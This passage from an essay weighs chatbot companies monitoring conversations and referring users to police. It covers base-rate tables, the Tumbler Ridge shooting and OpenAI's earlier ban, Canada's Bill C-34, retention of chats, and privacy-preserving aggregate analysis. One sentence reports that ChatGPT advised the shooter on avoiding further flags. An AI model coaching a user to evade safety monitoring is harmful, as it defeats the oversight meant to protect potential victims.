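| | Real threats found | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right | Real threats missed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, no review | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% | 12 | 0 |
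| Low threshold, then review | 1,069 | 12,000 | 8% | 131 | 2,500 |
| High threshold, no review | 720 | 12,000 | 6% | 480 | 0 |
| High threshold, then review | 648 | 120 | 84% | 552 | 27 |

The last arrangement costs little to run and is usually right, but it misses nearly half of the threats. The table probably also overstates the reviewers' accuracy, because it assumes they are equally good at clearing everybody. A crime novel that set off the software may worry a reviewer for the same reason, and somebody who plans an attack but writes little about it may get past both.

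False alarms also add up. If the low-threshold detector flagged a different 0.1 per cent of innocent users every week, it would flag about one in twenty of them within a year.

The same detector would do much better with suicidal users, because there are far more of them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). At that rate, 1.8 million of 1.2 billion users would be at risk, and about 60 per cent of the detector's flags would be correct. That is accurate enough for offering a helpline number, which does little harm if the user doesn't need it, but not nearly accurate enough for sending police to three million homes a week.

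OpenAI's real referrals are much rarer than any in the table. Rijo (2026) reports the company's figure for July to September in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, and it comes to a little over 15 a week. Either real threats are far rarer than one in a million or OpenAI refers only a small part of them. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

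### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts the previous June.

OpenAI gave its account of that decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had then reviewed it for breaches of the rules and for possible referral to the police. They banned it but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI has not published the messages. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes them as discussions of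 gun violence and cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of the company's safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

The detector flagged the danger and the reviewers recognized it. The failure came at the last step, when the company decided that the case did not meet its threshold, and more scanning would not have changed that decision.

The ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but discovered her second account only after her name became public. Mark Follman of Mother Jones magazine reviewed large parts of both accounts. He told Vennavally-Rao that they contained long fantasies about mass killing, and reported that the chatbot had advised her on avoiding further flags. OpenAI has not answered his question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

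O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user need not mention a target, a means and a time, and would refer the June account if it found it today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Global News asked exactly when the new criteria had taken effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned. In March, Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

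The Canadian government's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt somebody, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human immediately available. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the national police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The bill relies on companies disclosing their policies and statistics instead of imposing a duty to report, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The bill was still in committee on 5 December, and members will consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)).

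The interruption has an advantage over a referral because software can carry it out without any employee reading the conversation. But it would have had little effect on a user who did not want help.

In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and its applications' interactions with the shooter. When OpenAI did not comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company in September to produce the information. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Nearly ten months after the shooting, the public still depends largely on OpenAI's letter and one journalist's sources for information.

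### The case for telling the police

A chatbot company that reads a user's detailed plan to kill someone may be the only other party that knows about it. Society already expects others in this position to act. In Tarasoff (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if that means breaking confidentiality. A chatbot company has less training than a therapist and doesn't know the user personally, but it may have months of the user's messages.

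In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and he was soon describing plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his ChatGPT messages to the local sheriff, and the police arrested him in May. The woman had already kept screenshots of his harassing messages. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). His lawyer said he owned no guns, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but he was already committing a crime against her, and OpenAI's referral helped the police stop it.

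Supporters of more reporting can also argue that a missed threat, which can lead to deaths, is much worse than a frightening visit to an innocent person. The strength of this argument depends on the numbers. Suppose that one in a hundred of the real threats in the table would end in a killing, and that a referral prevents half of those killings. With review and the high threshold, the company's referrals save about three lives a week and send the police to 120 innocent people. The low threshold saves about five lives but sends the police to 12,000 innocent people. Saving the two extra lives therefore requires nearly 12,000 extra visits, some of them to people in a mental health crisis, for whom an armed officer at the door can itself be dangerous. Many people would accept the visits made under the high threshold but hesitate to add so many more to save two more lives.

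These figures are invented, but the reasoning supports reporting explicit plans and being much more careful about vague ones. It also supports a public rule on when to report. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, stress that OpenAI's leadership applied an internal threshold when it decided against calling the police. A company may set such a threshold too high because it wants to avoid trouble with its customers, or too low after a tragedy because it wants to avoid blame.

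### The case for leaving conversations alone

American police normally have to show a judge probable cause and get a warrant before they can make a company hand over the content of someone's messages. They don't need a warrant when the company refers a conversation to them voluntarily. OpenAI received 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. It reported disclosing data in response to 62 of those 75. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it made more than 200 voluntary referrals. Conversations may therefore now reach the police more often through company referrals than through government demands.

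A law that made companies search every chat for the police could also make some dangerous people harder to convict. The US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but usually not a company's checks of its own service for its own reasons. If the state orders the search, a court may treat the company as the state's agent, and a defendant could try to have the evidence thrown out. In Canada, a law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary, according to the Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026) statement.

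Referrals also harm people who may have done nothing. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer arrested after OpenAI passed on messages in which he allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida file also lacked the replies. Without them, investigators can't tell whether the user was answering a question, continuing a story or following the chatbot's lead. A company that refers a user should therefore send both sides of the conversation.

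Stored conversations can also be used for purposes unrelated to safety, such as lawsuits. OpenAI normally deletes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. The order covered most consumer accounts, including those of people who had no part in the dispute and had asked about private matters such as a rash or a divorce. It did not cover business customers under certain contracts. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

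Safety monitoring gives companies a reason to keep more of what users say. A policy Anthropic published in 2025 allows it to keep, for up to two years, conversations that break its rules, even if the user deletes them. These records help staff recognise a pattern over several months and can help a harmed user prove a claim. But as long as they exist, a court or future government could also obtain them, or a thief could steal them.

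Monitoring may do the most harm to people who stop talking about their violent thoughts. Someone who fears a police visit may not mention such thoughts to a chatbot, and so may never be shown a helpline number. Research on therapists suggests this danger is real. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared US states over time and found that laws requiring therapists to warn of threats were associated with about 5 per cent more homicides, probably because patients concealed their thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. States differ in many other ways, and a chatbot is not a therapist, so the figure may not apply to chatbot monitoring. Still, anyone counting the attacks that referrals prevent should also try to count the people who no longer ask for help.

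In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist accepts that reporting the Tumbler Ridge account to the police would have been better than only banning it. But he opposes lowering the threshold for such reports, and proposes that companies publish their standards and yearly totals of their disclosures to the police. Bill C-34 includes much of this proposal. The passages reproduced in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* would require social media services to disclose their criteria for notifying the police and the number of notifications, and the chatbot rules appear to follow the same model.

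Publication would let people argue about the threshold, but it would not show whether staff apply it well. An independent inspector could check that by reading cases, with names removed, that investigators examined closely and decided not to refer. A random sample of dismissed flags would be nearly useless, because with the low threshold in the table, reviewers dismiss about 1.2 million flags a week, of which 119 concern real threats. A sample of 1,000 would probably include none of those 119.

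### Patterns without conversations

Many questions about chatbots can be answered without identifying users. Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use its models without having staff read their chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few people. A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that might still identify someone. Analysts see the size of each group and a label such as "advice on asthma symptoms". In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed how common the topics were with 94 per cent accuracy.

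An authority could use such a system to learn how often a medical chatbot tells people with severe asthma to wait, and in which languages most often. It could then order a fix that helps every patient, without learning their names. The same method can reduce false alarms. Anthropic found groups of harmless conversations that its safety software had wrongly flagged, including job seekers uploading their own CVs and players discussing Dungeons & Dragons. Correcting such errors lowers f in the formula, which spares innocent users without letting more threats through.

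Counts for small groups can still identify someone, particularly when a reader already knows something about that person. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding a random number to each published count. A setting called ε limits how much one person's data can affect the results. Adding or removing that person may change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so the result reveals very little about whether a particular person is in the data. For a simple count with one entry per person, the standard method then adds noise with an average size of 10. That is enough to hide a true count of one, but it makes little difference to an official who wants to know whether 40,000 or 60,000 people received bad asthma advice.

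That protection would also have prevented aggregate analysis from identifying the Tumbler Ridge account. The 1,200 real threats in the example would be spread over many countries, languages and subjects, so a rule that discards small groups would remove most of them. The company runs the analysis on its own computers, so an authority needs the right to test the system with artificial conversations before relying on the results.
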